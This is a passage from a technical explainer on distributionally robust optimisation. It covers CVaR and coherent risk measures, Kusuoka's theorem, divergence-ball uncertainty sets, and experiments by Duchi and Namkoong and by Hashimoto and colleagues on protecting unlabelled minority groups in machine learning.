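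With 100 people and $\alpha=0.5$, nobody can have a weight above 0.02, so the 20 Bs can make up at most 40% of the adversary's population. At that share, Model 1's loss is $0.1+0.9\times0.4=0.46$, which equals the CVaR calculated earlier. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.2, the Bs' share can be at most $0.2/\alpha$.

The cap also has a meaning in terms of subgroups. Duchi and Namkoong point out that $Q$ satisfies it exactly when the data distribution $P$ is a mixture

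$$P=\beta Q+(1-\beta)R,\qquad \beta\ge\alpha,$$

for some other distribution $R$. If $P$ has this form, no likelihood ratio can exceed $1/\beta$, which is at most $1/\alpha$. Conversely, if the ratios respect the cap and $\alpha<1$, then $R=(P-\alpha Q)/(1-\alpha)$ has no negative weights and completes the mixture. CVaR is therefore the average loss of the worst subpopulation whose share is at least $\alpha$, and it bounds the loss of every such group, labelled or not.

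These subpopulations can include fractions of examples. With three examples whose losses are 3, 2 and 1 and $\alpha=0.5$, the worst subpopulation consists of the first example and half of the second, and its average loss is 2.67. If only whole examples were allowed, the worst group containing at least half of the data would be the first two examples, with an average loss of 2.5. The difference is negligible in a large dataset.

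### Kusuoka's theorem

CVaR is law-invariant, meaning it depends only on the distribution of losses, not on which examples have them. In 2001 Shigeo Kusuoka proved that every law-invariant coherent measure is a worst-case mixture of CVaRs, provided that the probability space has no atoms (single outcomes with positive probability).

A training set does have atoms, but the theorem still holds if they all have equal weight, as Pichler and Shapiro (2012), in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, show. The proof for this case is short. If swapping losses between examples never changes the measure, then for each $Q$ in the set $\mathcal{U}$ the set also contains every reordering of its weights. The worst ordering gives the largest weight to the largest loss, the second largest to the second largest, and so on. Sort the losses and the weights from largest to smallest, write $L_{(k)}$ and $q_{(k)}$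 for the sorted values, and set $q_{(n+1)}=0$. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^n q_{(k)}L_{(k)}=\sum_{k=1}^n k\,\big(q_{(k)}-q_{(k+1)}\big)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{k/n}(L),$$

because $\mathrm{CVaR}_{k/n}$ is the average of the $k$ largest losses. The coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, so the right-hand side is a mixture of CVaRs, and $\rho$ is the largest such mixture over the set. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four examples, for instance, put 10% on the CVaR of the worst example, 20% on that of the worst two, 30% on that of the worst three and 40% on the plain average.

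The theorem can fail when examples have unequal weights. Suppose that one example has probability 0.3 and another 0.7, and let the measure be the loss on the first. This measure is coherent, and it is law-invariant because the distribution determines which loss has probability 0.3. But if the first loss is 0 and the second is 1, the measure is 0, while every CVaR is at least the mean of 0.7. *Kusuoka Representations of Coherent Risk Measures in General Probability Spaces* (2013) shows that the theorem still holds for measures that extend coherently to all finite distributions, which the measure in this example does not.

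Duchi and Namkoong apply Kusuoka's theorem to sets of distributions $Q$ whose divergence from the data is limited. The worst-case loss over such a set corresponds to drawing a subpopulation size at random, from the least favourable distribution of sizes, and measuring the loss of the worst subpopulation at least that large. They add that it is hard to work out exactly which sizes correspond to a given divergence limit.

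Risk measures that use group labels fall outside the theorem. Suppose a third model has a loss of 1.0 on 20 of the As and 0.1 on everybody else. It has the same distribution of losses as model 1, so every law-invariant measure gives the two models the same value. The third model's average loss is 0.325 for group A and 0.1 for group B, so its worst-group loss is 0.325, compared with 1.0 for model 1. A developer who cares about this difference needs group labels or some other information about who bears the losses.

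### Penalties in place of a hard limit

A coherent measure treats every distribution in its set as fully relevant and every distribution outside it as irrelevant. Convex risk measures, the broader class that does without positive homogeneity, allow degrees. Under similar technical conditions they have the form

$$\rho(L)=\sup_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-c(Q)\big\},$$

where $c(Q)$ is a penalty that grows as $Q$ becomes less plausible, and may be infinite. Föllmer and Weber describe the distributions with a finite penalty as models that one takes more or less seriously. The formula also gives a guarantee that weakens gradually: the expected loss under any $Q$ is at most $\rho(L)+c(Q)$.

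Coherence is the case in which each penalty is either 0 or infinite. The smallest penalty that yields a given $\rho$ is $c(Q)=\sup_M\{\mathbb{E}_Q[M]-\rho(M)\}$. If $\rho$ is positively homogeneous, replacing $M$ by $2M$ doubles the expression in braces, but the supremum stays the same because it already covers every list $M$. Therefore $c(Q)=2c(Q)$, so $c(Q)$ is either 0 or infinite, since it cannot be negative when $\rho(0)=0$.

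Without homogeneity, the units of the loss can affect which model ranks better. In the running example, let the adversary choose group B's share $q$ at a penalty of $3(q-0.2)^2$. Model 1 has a penalised worst case of 0.348, at $q=0.35$, and model 2 has 0.368, at $q=0.25$, so model 1 is better. If we double all the losses and keep the same penalty, the worst cases become 0.83 for model 1 and 0.75 for model 2, so model 2 is better. A developer who uses a penalty therefore has to choose its strength relative to the scale of the loss.

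### Ambiguity aversion

Economists reached the same formulas by studying choices under unknown probabilities. The standard theory, which Leonard Savage put into axioms in 1954, describes a rational person as maximising expected utility under one probability distribution. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed a choice that challenges it. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. A player bets on a colour and wins by drawing a ball of that colour. Many people prefer the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single distribution can explain this, because red and black in the second urn would each need a probability below one half.

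Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler explained the preference in 1989 with maxmin expected utility, in which a person judges each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. Suppose the person thinks the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%. The worst-case chance of losing is then 70% for either colour, compared with 50% in the first urn. If we count a loss as negative utility, the person is solving a DRO problem. Subadditivity corresponds to the benefit of hedging. Someone who bets on both colours in the second urn is certain to lose exactly one bet, even though the two worst-case probabilities of losing add up to 1.4.

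Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini weakened the axioms further in 2006. Their variational preferences replace the set with a penalty, so they generalise maxmin expected utility just as convex risk measures generalise coherent ones. Föllmer and Weber explain that in these theories the curvature of the utility function represents ordinary risk aversion, while the set or penalty represents distrust of the probability model.

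Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent came to the subject from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even if the model of the system is somewhat wrong. In their economic models, a household or central bank has one reference model and considers alternatives to it, each penalised in proportion to its relative entropy, a measure of how far it diverges from the reference. This penalty leads to the entropic risk measure.

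Kusuoka's theorem does not apply to Ellsberg's players, who may judge bets on the first urn by their distribution alone but cannot do so for the second, because its probabilities are unknown. *Partially Law-Invariant Risk Measures* (2024) generalises the theorem to coherent measures that are law-invariant only for some losses, such as those with known probabilities.

### Three readings of one formula

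A CVaR of 1.0 at $\alpha=0.2$ can reflect a dislike of large losses, doubt about the data or concern for a minority. The calculation is the same in all three cases, but the meaning of $Q$ and the reasons that would justify the choice of $\alpha$ differ.

Someone who dislikes large losses may still be sure of the distribution. The weights in $Q$ then express only how much more a large loss matters than a small one, and $\alpha$ is a preference that more data would not change. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) assumes known distributions and derives a family of measures that includes CVaR. Its main axiom concerns two institutions that toss a coin to decide which of them takes which of two losses. The axiom requires that a side payment, agreed in advance and dependent on the toss, can reduce each institution's risk to the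 average of the two losses' separate risks, or arbitrarily close to it, but never below it.

The earlier coin toss between a bond and a certain loss of 80 illustrates the axiom. The bond and the certain loss each have a CVaR of 80 at 5%, but if two institutions toss a coin for them, each institution's CVaR is 88. If whichever institution gets the bond also pays 40 to the other, each loses 140 with probability 2% and 40 otherwise, which brings its CVaR back to 80. VaR fails the axiom, and so does an average of two CVaRs at different levels, even though that average is coherent.

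If the true distribution is uncertain, each $Q$ is a candidate for it, and the set should contain the distributions that the evidence has not ruled out, as the confidence regions described earlier do. If the set contains the true distribution, the worst-case average loss is an upper bound on the average loss over the whole population, but that population average can be low even when one group is served badly.

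For somebody concerned with subgroups, the data distribution can be exactly right, since each relevant $Q$ describes people who are already in the population. Here $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group that needs protection, and the bound is on the group's average loss. However, a high tail risk does not always mean that one group is worse off than another. Suppose that each of the 100 people has an independent 20% chance of a loss of 1.0 on each use of a model, and otherwise a loss of 0.1. Over many uses, the distribution of losses is the same as for model 1, so CVaR at 0.2 is again 1.0. But everybody now has an expected loss of 0.28, whereas model 1 puts all the large losses on the same 20 people.

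### What the fields can borrow from each other

The equivalence lets researchers reuse results without deciding between these interpretations. In machine learning, they can use the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula to turn a min-max problem over $n$ weights into a minimisation with one extra variable. They can also build new sets from existing ones. Ang and colleagues show that the larger of two coherent measures corresponds to the convex hull of their two sets, and a weighted average of measures to the same weighted average of the sets. For example, an objective that is half average loss and half CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ keeps every likelihood ratio between 0.5 and 3, so no example drops out of training.

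Duchi and Namkoong use another known property of law-invariant coherent risk measures, which is that one model is no riskier than another if its loss is no more likely to exceed any given threshold. Suppose that an outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus symmetric, single-peaked noise. The squared error from the true coefficients is then no more likely to exceed any threshold than the error from other coefficients. The true coefficients therefore minimise both the average loss and the worst-case loss over any divergence-based set, so DRO of this kind cannot improve on ordinary regression in this case, given enough data.

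The theorem also lets investors restate a CVaR limit in concrete terms. Bertsimas and colleagues describe how a coherent measure determines the uncertainty set of a robust portfolio problem. For CVaR at 5% and 300 equally weighted months of returns, the set consists of all averages of 15 of those months and all mixtures of these averages. A portfolio meets the limit exactly when its average loss over every set of 15 months is no greater than the limit.

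Ang and colleagues hope the link will answer the common criticism that uncertainty sets are arbitrary. It does so only in part, because the theorem holds for every non-empty set. The set whose only member is "all As" yields a coherent measure that gives group B no weight. One could also require the measure to exceed the average loss whenever losses vary. For finite data, Ang and colleagues prove that a measure meets this requirement exactly when its set includes every small reweighting of the examples. CVaR meets it for every $\alpha$ below 1, but the worst-group loss does not. If a fifth of each group has a loss of 1.0 and everybody else has 0.1, the worst-group loss is 0.28, the same as the average. A developer who wants equal averages across groups may not mind this, so failing the requirement does not make the set wrong.

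Coherence does not determine the size of the set either. Model 2 is better under CVaR at 0.5 and model 1 is better under CVaR at 0.8, yet both measures satisfy all four axioms. Duchi and Namkoong leave how to choose the set as an open question, but in practice they suggest comparing candidate sets by the loss of the resulting models on held-out groups that stand in for the unknown ones.

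## Divergence balls: reweighting the training data

The uncertainty set for CVaR caps the weight of each example separately. A divergence ball instead limits how uneven the weights are overall, so the adversary can give a few examples very large weights if it changes the others only slightly. The modeller chooses a radius, which sets how far the population may shift, and a divergence, which determines how much each kind of shift counts towards that limit.

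### f-divergences

An f-divergence measures how far an alternative distribution $Q$ is from the training distribution $P$. If $Q$ gives example $i$ the weight $q_i$, the example's likelihood ratio is $nq_i$. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the divergence is

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(nq_i).$$

The divergence is zero when $Q=P$, because every ratio is then 1. It is never negative, because $f$ is convex and the ratios average 1. The ball of radius $r$ contains every $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ is at most $r$.

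Taking $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence, the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1. Many papers use half this amount, so their radius $\rho$ corresponds to $r=2\rho$ here.

### The worst case over a chi-square ball

Write $L$ for the loss and $W$ for the likelihood ratio, so that $\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\mathbb{E}[WL]$. Since $W$ averages 1, its chi-square divergence is $\mathbb{E}[W^2]-1$, and the ball contains every $Q$ with $\mathbb{E}[W^2]\le 1+r$. For any threshold $\eta$,

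$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\eta+\mathbb{E}[W(L-\eta)]\le\eta+\mathbb{E}[W(L-\eta)_+]\le\eta+\sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(L-\eta)_+^2]}.$$

The first inequality drops the negative terms, and the second is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Each threshold therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case, and the lowest of these bounds is the worst case itself:

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(L-\eta)_+^2]}\Big\}.$$

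To check that the adversary can reach this value, set the slope in $\eta$ to zero. This gives $\mathbb{E}[(L-\eta)_+^2]=(1+r)\,(\mathbb{E}[(L-\eta)_+])^2$. The ratios

$$W=\frac{(L-\eta)_+}{\mathbb{E}[(L-\eta)_+]}$$

then average 1, satisfy $\mathbb{E}[W^2]=1+r$ and turn both inequalities into equalities. The only exception is a ball so large that the adversary can put all the weight on the examples with the highest loss, in which case the worst case is that loss.

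Examples with losses below $\eta$ get no weight. Above $\eta$, an example's weight is proportional to how far its loss exceeds $\eta$. CVaR instead gives equal weight to all examples above its threshold, however large their losses.

When the radius is small, $\eta$ lies below every loss and no example drops out. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{mean}+\sqrt{r}\times\text{standard deviation},$$

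as Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show. An example with loss $L$ has the ratio $1+\sqrt{r}\,(L-\text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, and the short formula is exact as long as none of these ratios is negative. Take losses of 1, 2 and 3 with $r=1$. The short formula gives 2.82, but only by assigning the first example a weight of $-0.07$. The true adversary drops that example, puts weights of 0.21 and 0.79 on the other two, and reaches 2.79. Because no weight is negative, the worst case over the ball is coherent at every radius, unlike the short formula.

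In the running example, model 1 has a mean loss of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.36, while model 2 has a mean loss of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.12. All weights stay positive until $r=4$. Up to that point, the adversary raises group B's share to $0.2+0.4\sqrt r$, and the worst-case mean loss is $0.28+0.36\sqrt r$ for model 1 and $0.36+0.12\sqrt r$ for model 2.

| $r$ | Group B's share | Worst case, model 1 | Worst case, model 2 |
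|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 1/9 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The models tie at $r=1/9$, where Bs again make up a third of the adversary's population. At $r=4$ each model reaches its worst-group loss, because the adversary can now choose a population of Bs alone. That population has a ratio of 5 for a fifth of the people and 0 for the rest, so its divergence is $0.2\times16+0.8\times1=4$. At $r=9$ the short formula would give model 1 a value of 1.36, higher than anybody's loss, while the true worst case stays at 1.0.

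### Which ball gives which risk measure

CVaR fits the same scheme if $f$ is zero for ratios between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and infinite elsewhere. Other choices of $f$ give risk measures that researchers in finance and statistics developed separately.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, uses $f(t)=t\log t$ and equals $\mathbb{E}_Q[\log W]$. For any $t>0$, Jensen's inequality gives

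$$\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tL}]\ \ge\ t\,\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

with equality when $W$ is proportional to $e^{tL}$. If the ball has radius $-\log\alpha$, it follows that no $Q$ in it has an expected loss above $\frac{1}{t}(\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tL}]-\log\alpha)$. The lowest of these bounds is the worst case, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid named the entropic value-at-risk:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(L)=\inf_{t>0}\ \frac{1}{t}\Big(\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tL}]-\log\alpha\Big).$$

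Exponential weights are never zero, so every training example normally affects the entropic measure. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, compare it with CVaR for a normally distributed loss. If every loss below VaR falls by a fixed amount, CVaR stays the same however large that amount is, but the entropic measure falls. The exception is when the highest loss has a probability of at least $\alpha$. The KL ball then contains the distribution that puts all the weight on the cases with that loss, so the entropic measure equals the maximum loss, and reducing the other losses does not lower it.

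*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) lists the standard measures in increasing order of caution: the mean, CVaR, entropic value-at-risk and the maximum. Entropic value-at-risk is at least as large as CVaR because weights capped at $1/\alpha$ have a KL divergence of at most $\log(1/\alpha)$, so every reweighting allowed by CVaR also lies in the KL ball that defines entropic value-at-risk. For a normal loss at $\alpha=5\%$, CVaR is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and entropic value-at-risk is 2.45.

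The two measures can therefore rank two models differently at the same $\alpha$. In the running example at $\alpha=0.8$, group B's share can rise to exactly one half within the KL ball. Model 2 is then better under the entropic value-at-risk (0.45, against 0.55 for model 1), while model 1 is better under CVaR (0.325, against 0.375 for model 2). The models tie at $\alpha=0.6$ under CVaR and at about 0.95 under the entropic measure, so a developer who switches between the measures cannot simply keep the old $\alpha$.

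If the adversary pays a penalty of $D_{KL}/t$ instead of facing a hard limit, the same inequality gives the entropic risk measure:

$$\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\frac{1}{t}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}=\frac{1}{t}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tL}].$$

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, train models on this objective, which they call tilted empirical risk minimisation. It approaches the average loss as $t$ approaches zero and the largest loss as $t$ grows. For small $t$ it is roughly the mean plus $t/2$ times the variance. They also allow negative values of $t$, which reduce the influence of high-loss examples. This helps when those examples are errors in the data, but a badly served minority needs its high-loss examples to have more influence.

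Entropic risk is convex but not coherent, so $t$ has to suit the scale of the loss, like any penalty strength. In the running example, model 2 becomes better once $t$ exceeds about 1.14. Fixing $t$ also does not fix the radius, because the same $t$ produces a larger shift for a model with more uneven losses. Entropic value-at-risk instead adjusts $t$ for each model to keep the radius the same.

The Cressie-Read family connects these cases through a parameter $k$:

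$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}.$$

For $k>1$ and radius $\rho$, replacing the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality with Hölder's inequality in the earlier argument gives the worst case

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[(L-\eta)_+^{k_*}]\big)^{1/k_*}\Big\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Setting $k=2$ gives the chi-square result with $r=2\rho$. Letting $k$ approach 1 gives the KL divergence. As $k$ goes to infinity, $k_*$ falls to 1 and the formula takes the form of CVaR. Duchi and Namkoong note that Pavlo Krokhmal had already proposed these higher-moment measures as generalisations of CVaR.

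| Limit on the adversary | Risk measure | Likelihood ratio at loss $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every ratio at most $1/\alpha$ | CVaR | $1/\alpha$ above the threshold, 0 below |
| Chi-square at most $r$ | Second-moment measure | Proportional to $(L-\eta)_+$ |
| Cressie-Read at most $\rho$ | Higher-moment measure | Proportional to $(L-\eta)_+^{1/(k-1)}$ |
| KL at most $-\log\alpha$ | Entropic value-at-risk | Proportional to $e^{tL}$, with $t$ set by the radius |
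| KL penalty | Entropic risk | Proportional to $e^{tL}$, with $t$ fixed |

A smaller $k$ concentrates weight on the highest losses. At $k=1.5$ the weight grows with the square of the excess over the threshold, and at $k=4$ only with its cube root. The choice of divergence matters most when losses have heavy tails. Over a whole population, the worst case for a KL ball is finite only if $e^{tL}$ has a finite mean for some positive $t$, while the worst case for a Cressie-Read ball requires only that the loss have a finite moment of order $k_*$.

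Even a modest chi-square ball can give one example a lot of influence. With 10,000 examples and $r=1$, the adversary can raise a single example's ratio to about 101, giving it 1% of the total weight. If that example's label is wrong, training will put heavy weight on fitting the error. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) combines a divergence ball with a cap of $1/\alpha$ on every ratio. The resulting risk measure becomes CVaR when the ball is very large, and the ordinary measure for the ball when $\alpha$ approaches zero.

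Increasing the radius does not help a group that is missing from the data, because reweighting cannot create examples. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) calls this the blind spot of entropic value-at-risk, which does not depend on losses in states that have zero probability under the reference distribution. The same is true of every measure in the table. Wasserstein balls avoid this limitation because they let the adversary move the data points.

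### A radius that shrinks with the sample

Some researchers use a divergence ball only to get a lower average loss on new data from the same population. A model's average loss on $n$ training examples typically differs from its population average by an amount proportional to the standard deviation of its losses divided by $\sqrt n$. If the losses vary widely, a low training average may be partly luck. Minimising the training average plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/n}$ accounts for this, but that objective is generally not convex, even if the loss is.

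In their 2016 paper, Duchi and Namkoong replace it with the worst case over a chi-square ball of radius $r=2\rho/n$, for a constant $\rho$. For bounded losses that vary across examples, and enough data, this worst case equals

$$\text{mean}+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}}{n}}$$

with high probability. It is also convex whenever the loss is, since a maximum of convex functions is convex. The gain in accuracy over ERM can be large in specially constructed problems, though ERM is already essentially optimal for a correctly specified linear regression with normal noise.

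If the radius shrinks as the sample grows, DRO eventually stops protecting a minority. Suppose we set $\rho$ so that the two models in the running example tie when $n=100$. With 10,000 people in the same proportions, $r$ falls from 1/9 to 1/900. The worst cases are then 0.292 and 0.364, so DRO picks model 1, as ERM does.

Duchi and Namkoong tested the method on predicting whether an HIV-1 enzyme cuts a given protein fragment. Of the 6,590 examples, 1,360 belonged to the rarer class, in which the enzyme does cut. They trained logistic models on 50 random selections of nine tenths of the data, with these average error rates on the remaining tenth:

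| $\rho$ | Approximate $r$ | Error, rare class | Error, common class | Error, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0 | 18.79% | 3.17% | 6.39% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 17.04% | 3.02% | 5.92% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 16.33% | 3.20% | 5.92% |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 14.65% | 3.32% | 5.67% |

The largest radius helped the rare class most and did very little harm to the common class. But that radius is too large to be a small correction for sampling error. The rare class on its own has a divergence of about 3.8 from the full data, so a ball of radius 3.4 nearly contains it. The last row is therefore better evidence that the method protects a minority than that the variance theory is right. Duchi and Namkoong could not explain why the average logistic loss on the test data rose from 0.17 to 0.30 while the error rate fell.

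They found a similar trade-off in about 800,000 Reuters news articles, training on a tenth of them at a time. For economics, the rarest of four categories, ERM had a recall of 67.6% (the share of economics articles it identified) and a precision of 89.0% (the share of articles it labelled economics that belonged there). With $\rho=100{,}000$, or $r$ of about 2.5, DRO had a recall of 76.8% and a precision of 86.6%. Multiplying the radius by ten raised recall only to 79.7% and lowered precision to 74.8%.

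### A fixed radius against shifts in the population

In their later work on uniform performance, Duchi and Namkoong used a fixed radius, which they expected to raise the average loss but lower the loss on hard cases. In a simulation with 100 training points, they rotated the true boundary between two classes before testing. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the most cautious version of DRO, with $k=1.5$, had the lowest after large rotations.

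Their experiment on digits shows the effect on a hidden minority. They replaced some of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set with typewritten ones, without marking which images were typewritten. They took features from a neural network trained on these images and fitted a linear classifier to those features by ERM or by chi-square DRO with several radii. The table gives error rates on typewritten test digits for ERM and for DRO with $r=100$.

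| Typewritten share of training data | All digits, ERM | All digits, DRO | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% | 21.95% | 17.03% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% |
| 1.67% | 5.07% | 3.82% | 9.35% | 4.13% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% |

At a 1% share, DRO lowered the error on typewritten digits by 0.83 points overall and nearly halved it for the digit 9, one of the hardest, but the error on the digit 6 stayed at 7.97%. The error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 points and remained below 1%.

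The radius helps explain these results. A group that makes up a share $p$ of the data has a chi-square divergence of $1/p-1$, so a ball of radius 100 just includes the typewritten digits when their share is 1%. At 0.1% the radius would need to be 999, yet DRO still lowered the error. With no typewritten digits in training, the results were mixed, and the error on the digit 6 rose from 35.63% to 38.39%.

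Adding minority data worked about as well as changing the objective. Replacing another 400 handwritten images with typewritten ones raised the typewritten share from 1% to 1.67% and cut the ERM error to 5.07%, slightly below the DRO error at 1%. At the 1.67% share, DRO lowered the error further, to 3.82%, so combining the two worked better than either alone.

Duchi and Namkoong used regression to predict the rate of violent crime in 2,118 American communities from 122 attributes. They compared chi-square DRO with ridge, lasso and elastic net, three standard ways to restrict a linear model's coefficients, over 50 random splits into 1,800 training and 318 test communities. The median absolute error under DRO was similar or slightly higher, but the largest errors were much smaller. As the radius grew, the largest error kept falling and the median rose slowly. This is the expected trade-off,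 though a low maximum error does not show which kinds of community benefited.

The largest gains came in a task with 120 dog breeds. Duchi and Namkoong trained a separate classifier to distinguish each breed from all the others, using 100 images per breed, and counted a prediction as correct if the true breed was among the five highest scores. Accuracy on the breed each method handled worst was 17% with DRO and 3% with ERM. Average accuracy was also higher with DRO, at 38% compared with 28%, so there was no trade-off between average and worst-breed accuracy. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO acted partly as a regulariser, reducing overfitting. Class imbalance may also have contributed, since each classifier saw 100 images of its own breed and 11,900 of others. Giving the rare class more weight in ordinary training might have achieved some of the same gain, but they did not report that comparison.

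### Choosing the radius without knowing the groups

DRO may select the same model as ERM if the radius is too small, and the model may concentrate on a few extreme examples if the radius is too large. Accuracy on the hardest dog breeds began to fall once $r$ exceeded 20. Ordinary validation does not solve the problem, because it selects the radius with the lowest average loss on held-out data, which again favours average performance.

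Duchi and Namkoong propose two heuristics, which also select $k$. For the first, the developer sorts the training data by the outcome being predicted and divides them into five equal groups. A fifth of each group serves as validation data and the rest as training data. The developer trains a model for each candidate setting and keeps the one with the lowest loss on its worst validation group. In a simulated regression with a hidden minority of 10%, this lowered the minority's loss with little increase in the average loss. The heuristic assumes that the outcome groups are a reasonable stand-in for the real subgroups. This assumption can fail if a minority has the same range of outcomes as everybody else but a different relationship between inputs and outcomes.

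The second heuristic requires a small extra dataset from a group on which the model performs worse than average. The developer picks the setting with the lowest loss on that dataset. Duchi and Namkoong tested this on simulated data in which a hidden variable between 0 and 1 changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes, and values near 0 were rare. They trained on 1,000 examples and tuned on 100 with the variable at 0.5. The chosen model did well even at 0, and its average performance was only slightly worse, whereas the first heuristic was somewhat too conservative. This result may depend on the simulation, in which a setting that helped at 0.5 also helped at 0. When two badly served groups need different changes to the model, tuning on one may not help the other.

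## Protecting groups that are not labelled

Tuning on a small extra dataset requires examples from a badly served group, which a developer may not have. But setting the radius requires only a lower limit on the share of the population made up by the smallest group that needs protection. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used such a limit to train systems that users can leave if they are served badly.

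### From a group's share to a radius

Suppose that a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population $P$, and write $P_g$ for the group's distribution. As shown earlier, $P_g$ belongs to CVaR's uncertainty set, so the likelihood ratio $W$ of $P_g$ to $P$ is at most $1/\alpha$. Averaging $W^2$ over $P$ gives the same result as averaging $W$ over $P_g$, so

$$D_{\chi^2}(P_g\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[W^2]-1=\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[W]-1\le\frac{1}{\alpha}-1.$$

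The group's distribution therefore lies inside the chi-square ball of radius $1/\alpha-1$, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the worst-case average loss over that ball. This is true even if members of the group sometimes produce the same examples as other people.

Hashimoto and colleagues use the larger radius $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ because they bound $|W-1|$ by $1/\alpha-1$ at every example and square it. At $\alpha=0.2$ this radius is 16, whereas $1/\alpha-1$ is 4. A ball of radius $r$ contains every group with a share of at least $1/(1+r)$, so a radius of 16 covers groups as small as 5.9%. Their bound fails when $\alpha$ exceeds one half, because $|W-1|$ is 1 wherever $W$ is 0, but the smallest of several non-overlapping groups never has a share above one half.

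CVaR gives a tighter bound than the chi-square ball at either radius because, by the inequality above, the ball contains CVaR's whole uncertainty set. In the running example, suppose half of the Bs have a loss of 1.4 under model 1 and the other half 0.6, so that group B's average is still 1.0. CVaR at 0.2 is then 1.0, while the chi-square worst case is 1.08 at radius 4 and 1.4 at radius 16. Hashimoto and colleagues still preferred the chi-square ball because it was easy to optimise and outperformed other divergence balls in their tests.

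All these bounds are tightest when losses vary much more between groups than within them. They are loosest when a group with a low average loss has a tail of high-loss examples as large as the smallest group. DRO then upweights that tail and may do little for the group with the highest average loss.

### How ordinary training can drive a group away

Hashimoto and colleagues model a service that retrains on its current users. In each round, group $g$ has $N_g$ users with average loss $L_g$. A fraction $\nu(L_g)$ of them stay, and $b_g$ new users join:

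$$N_g^{(t+1)}=N_g^{(t)}\,\nu(L_g)+b_g.$$

The retention function $\nu$ falls as the loss rises. If one group starts with a slightly higher loss, it loses more users, so it has less influence on the next model and its loss rises further. This feedback is called disparity amplification.

It can start from perfect equality. Suppose that the model predicts a single number, that the right answer is $-1$ for one group and $+1$ for an equally large second group, and that the loss is the squared error. ERM predicts the mean, 0, and everybody has a loss of 1. Let retention be $\nu(L)=e^{-L}$. If the $+1$ group gains a small surplus of $d$ users, the mean moves towards $+1$, which lowers that group's loss and raises the other's. To first order, the next round's surplus is

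$$d'=\big(e^{-1}+2e^{-1}\big)\,d\approx1.10\,d.$$

The first term is the part of the surplus that would remain if the model stayed the same, and the second comes from the change in the model. The surplus grows by about 10% a round at first, and the prediction eventually approaches $+1$. The $-1$ group then has a loss of nearly 4 and keeps about 2% of its users each round.

The general condition has the same two parts. If $K$ groups have equal sizes and losses at a balance point, and the loss is strongly convex, the balance is unstable when

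$$\nu(L)+\frac{|\nu'(L)|}{K}\,\lambda_{\max}>1.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $GH^{-1}G^\top$, where the rows of $G$ are the gradients of the groups' losses and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how strongly a change in the groups' shares alters their losses, and it equals 4 in the example. The balance is therefore likely to be unstable when users react sharply to errors or when the groups need very different models. With absolute error, no retention function can stabilise the balance, because the best prediction jumps to the larger group as soon as the sizes differ.

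In a simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues drew two groups from two Gaussian distributions in the plane. One straight boundary classified both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone was no better than chance on the other. Each group gained 1,000 users per round and retained a fraction equal to the model's accuracy on that group. Under ERM, random fluctuations eventually favoured one group, and in most runs the other group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Chi-square DRO, with the smallest group's share assumed to be 0.2, kept that accuracy at about 0.8. When one group made up 1% of the data, DRO still classified 75% of its members correctly.

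They also prove that a group's share stays above a chosen minimum if the robust loss remains below a threshold in every round. For example, if two groups gain users at the same rate, the minimum share is 20%, and retention equals accuracy but stays below 90%, the robust error rate must be at most 0.25. Developers rarely know how users respond to errors, so this condition is hard to check.

### The autocomplete study

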